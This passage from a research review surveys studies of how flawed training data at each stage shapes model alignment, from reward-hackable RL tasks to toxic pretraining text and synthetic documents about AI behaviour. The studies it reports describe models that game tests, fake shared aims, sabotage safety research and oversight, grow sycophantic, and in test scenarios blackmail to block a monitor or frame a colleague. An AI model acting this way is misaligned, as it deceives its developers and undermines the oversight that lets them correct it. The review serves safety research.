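MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study of the consequences in November 2025. They trained models on coding tasks from the company's own RL that had such loopholes. The models learned to cheat, then misbehaved in other settings. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, safety training on varied situations, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't learn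 to associate cheating with being a bad assistant. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes this as the most reliable remedy in that study.

The effect also appeared in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 103 programming problems. The tests for these problems were wrong, so the model had to cheat to pass them. For example, it could end its program before the tests ran or return the expected outputs without computing them. The prompt hinted at both tricks. Training lasted 24 updates of four problems each. By the end, the models that had learned the tricks used them nearly every time.

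Jose and Stastny then scored the models on eight kinds of misbehaviour in simulated conversations and on two workplace scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. The table shows the average misalignment scores, and higher is worse.

| Training | Learned to cheat | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
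| Tasks with loopholes | yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Tasks with loopholes, inoculation prompt | yes | about the same as for models that never cheated |
| Documents approving of cheating, then tasks with loopholes | yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Repairing the tasks also prevented the increase. The last row shows an attempt to inoculate the model before RL by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that describe reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model's answers were favourable to cheating, even when it was challenged, but RL made it more misaligned than any model that had not been trained on the documents. The documents therefore did not prevent the increase, although a sentence or two in the RL prompt did. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour.

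Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute got several open models to cheat consistently, but the resulting misalignment was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. In one set-up, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model became less misaligned after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in these experiments.

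Bad habits still spread in narrower tests. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with graders that rewarded wrong answers, and it became misaligned in several fields. They conclude that training must find the misaligned character easily, since the graders' scores carry so little information. When they rewarded cheating on real coding problems, the model showed no misalignment on the 44 prompts, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%.

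In early work on *MiMo-V2.6*, the model sometimes fixed a bug by installing a newer version of the same software and reading the solution there. As part of checking their verifiers, the developers had a separate agent try to cheat until it found no more exploits. They also added documents about good behaviour to midtraining, which suggests they didn't expect that repairing the tasks would be enough.

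### Toxic and dangerous text in pretraining

Bad text has less predictable effects in pretraining, and some of it can make a model easier to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts from the ToxiGen test.

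| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The 4chan text made the base model more toxic but made the corrected models less toxic, though the difference was small for SFT. Li and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text represent toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so a correction can target it without disturbing much else. Steering became less effective again when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%. The models were small, and the best share could be quite different for a larger one.

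Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that avoiding harmful text can make a model less safe. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added examples of refusals and harmful pages that a model had rewritten to explain the danger. With ordinary text generation, adding this material at 20% or 60% produced the safest base models, and using only safe text throughout produced the least safe. But a later start also meant fewer safety examples in total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

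*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data could keep a model from learning facts that could help someone build a biological weapon, using harmless questions on related biology to measure what the model knew. Removing 8–9% of the documents before pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models did not measurably harm their other abilities. The gap in knowledge persisted through 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, whereas other work had found that a few hundred updates or fewer could undo safeguards added after pretraining. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

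To reconcile these results, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents leaves a lasting gap in the model's knowledge. A tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, by contrast, requires no precise knowledge, and a model that has never seen examples of it may be worse at recognising and avoiding it. If this is right, an ordinary quality filter that mistakenly removes a useful subject could also leave a gap that later stages can't easily fill.

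Research on deliberate poisoning shows that a very small share of planted text can change a model's behaviour, so developers can't rely on the size of the corpus to make every bad document harmless.

### Documents about how AI should behave

Newer work adds text about desirable AI behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and added 1% synthetic text, made up of stories, articles and papers about AI systems facing difficult choices. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned one.

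| Pretraining data | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. After SFT and preference tuning, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained with the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with the misaligned documents also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, much like the models trained on 4chan text.

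Tice and colleagues also varied the timing. Adding 500 million tokens of the documents only in midtraining, or only in the last 1% of base-model training, changed the base models more than spreading 5.5 billion tokens throughout, whether the documents were aligned or misaligned. In some cases, adding the misaligned documents late also made the model worse after post-training, while spreading them throughout did not. This is good evidence that bad text does more damage per token near the end of pretraining. However, each version was a single training run, and the test consisted of choices between two written options.

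The benefits of the aligned documents may not last through a modern reasoning pipeline. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test with a model similar to o4-mini and about 340 million tokens of the same documents. The aligned documents still helped on the multiple-choice questions, though less than before. In most conversation tests, aligned and misaligned documents gave similar results after RL. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither differed clearly from using no documents. Different documents may work better. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on discussions of the principles the models should follow, and report that this substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents.

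### Comparing the damage across stages

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison. It introduces a task in which a model assigns ships to a trade route, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest ship. In midtraining, the model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. SFT then used 8,192 examples in which both methods led to the same choice. In new cases where the two methods conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

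When the researchers replaced 164 of the SFT examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper ship over the charter, that rate fell to 13%. The reverse experiment, with a model midtrained to save money, had a similar but weaker effect. Baines and colleagues report 45,000 tokens of conflicting data in one place and 80,000 in another, but by either count the midtraining documents contained over 2,000 times as many. In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

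This is strong evidence that a few late examples can override a great deal of earlier text. It doesn't fairly measure damage per token, because the SFT examples had the same form as the test and the midtraining documents mostly didn't. The other 98% of the SFT data also favored neither motive. If those examples had clearly supported the charter, 164 contrary ones might have mattered much less.

Comparisons between separate studies are less reliable still. Misalignment appeared with 1,500 wrong health answers in SFT and with 103 flawed tasks in RL, but these counts don't establish that a bad RL task does about 15 times as much harm as a bad demonstration. All the RL tasks were flawed, compared with a quarter of the SFT examples, and the RL prompts described the tricks. Each RL task also used more compute than a demonstration because it produced several rollouts. The two studies also used different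 models and tests.

No study has put the same harmful content into pretraining, SFT and RL for one model, with the same test and equal numbers of examples or equal compute. A full comparison would also include the training that normally follows each stage, since errors in pretraining may fade during SFT and RL, while errors in the last stage reach users unless the developer notices them. For now, Wang and colleagues' advice to check data near the end of training most carefully is reasonable, especially for demonstrations of bad conduct and tasks that reward cheating. This doesn't mean early data needs less care, because about 140 good examples nearly removed one kind of late damage, while 300 million tokens did not fill a gap left by pretraining.
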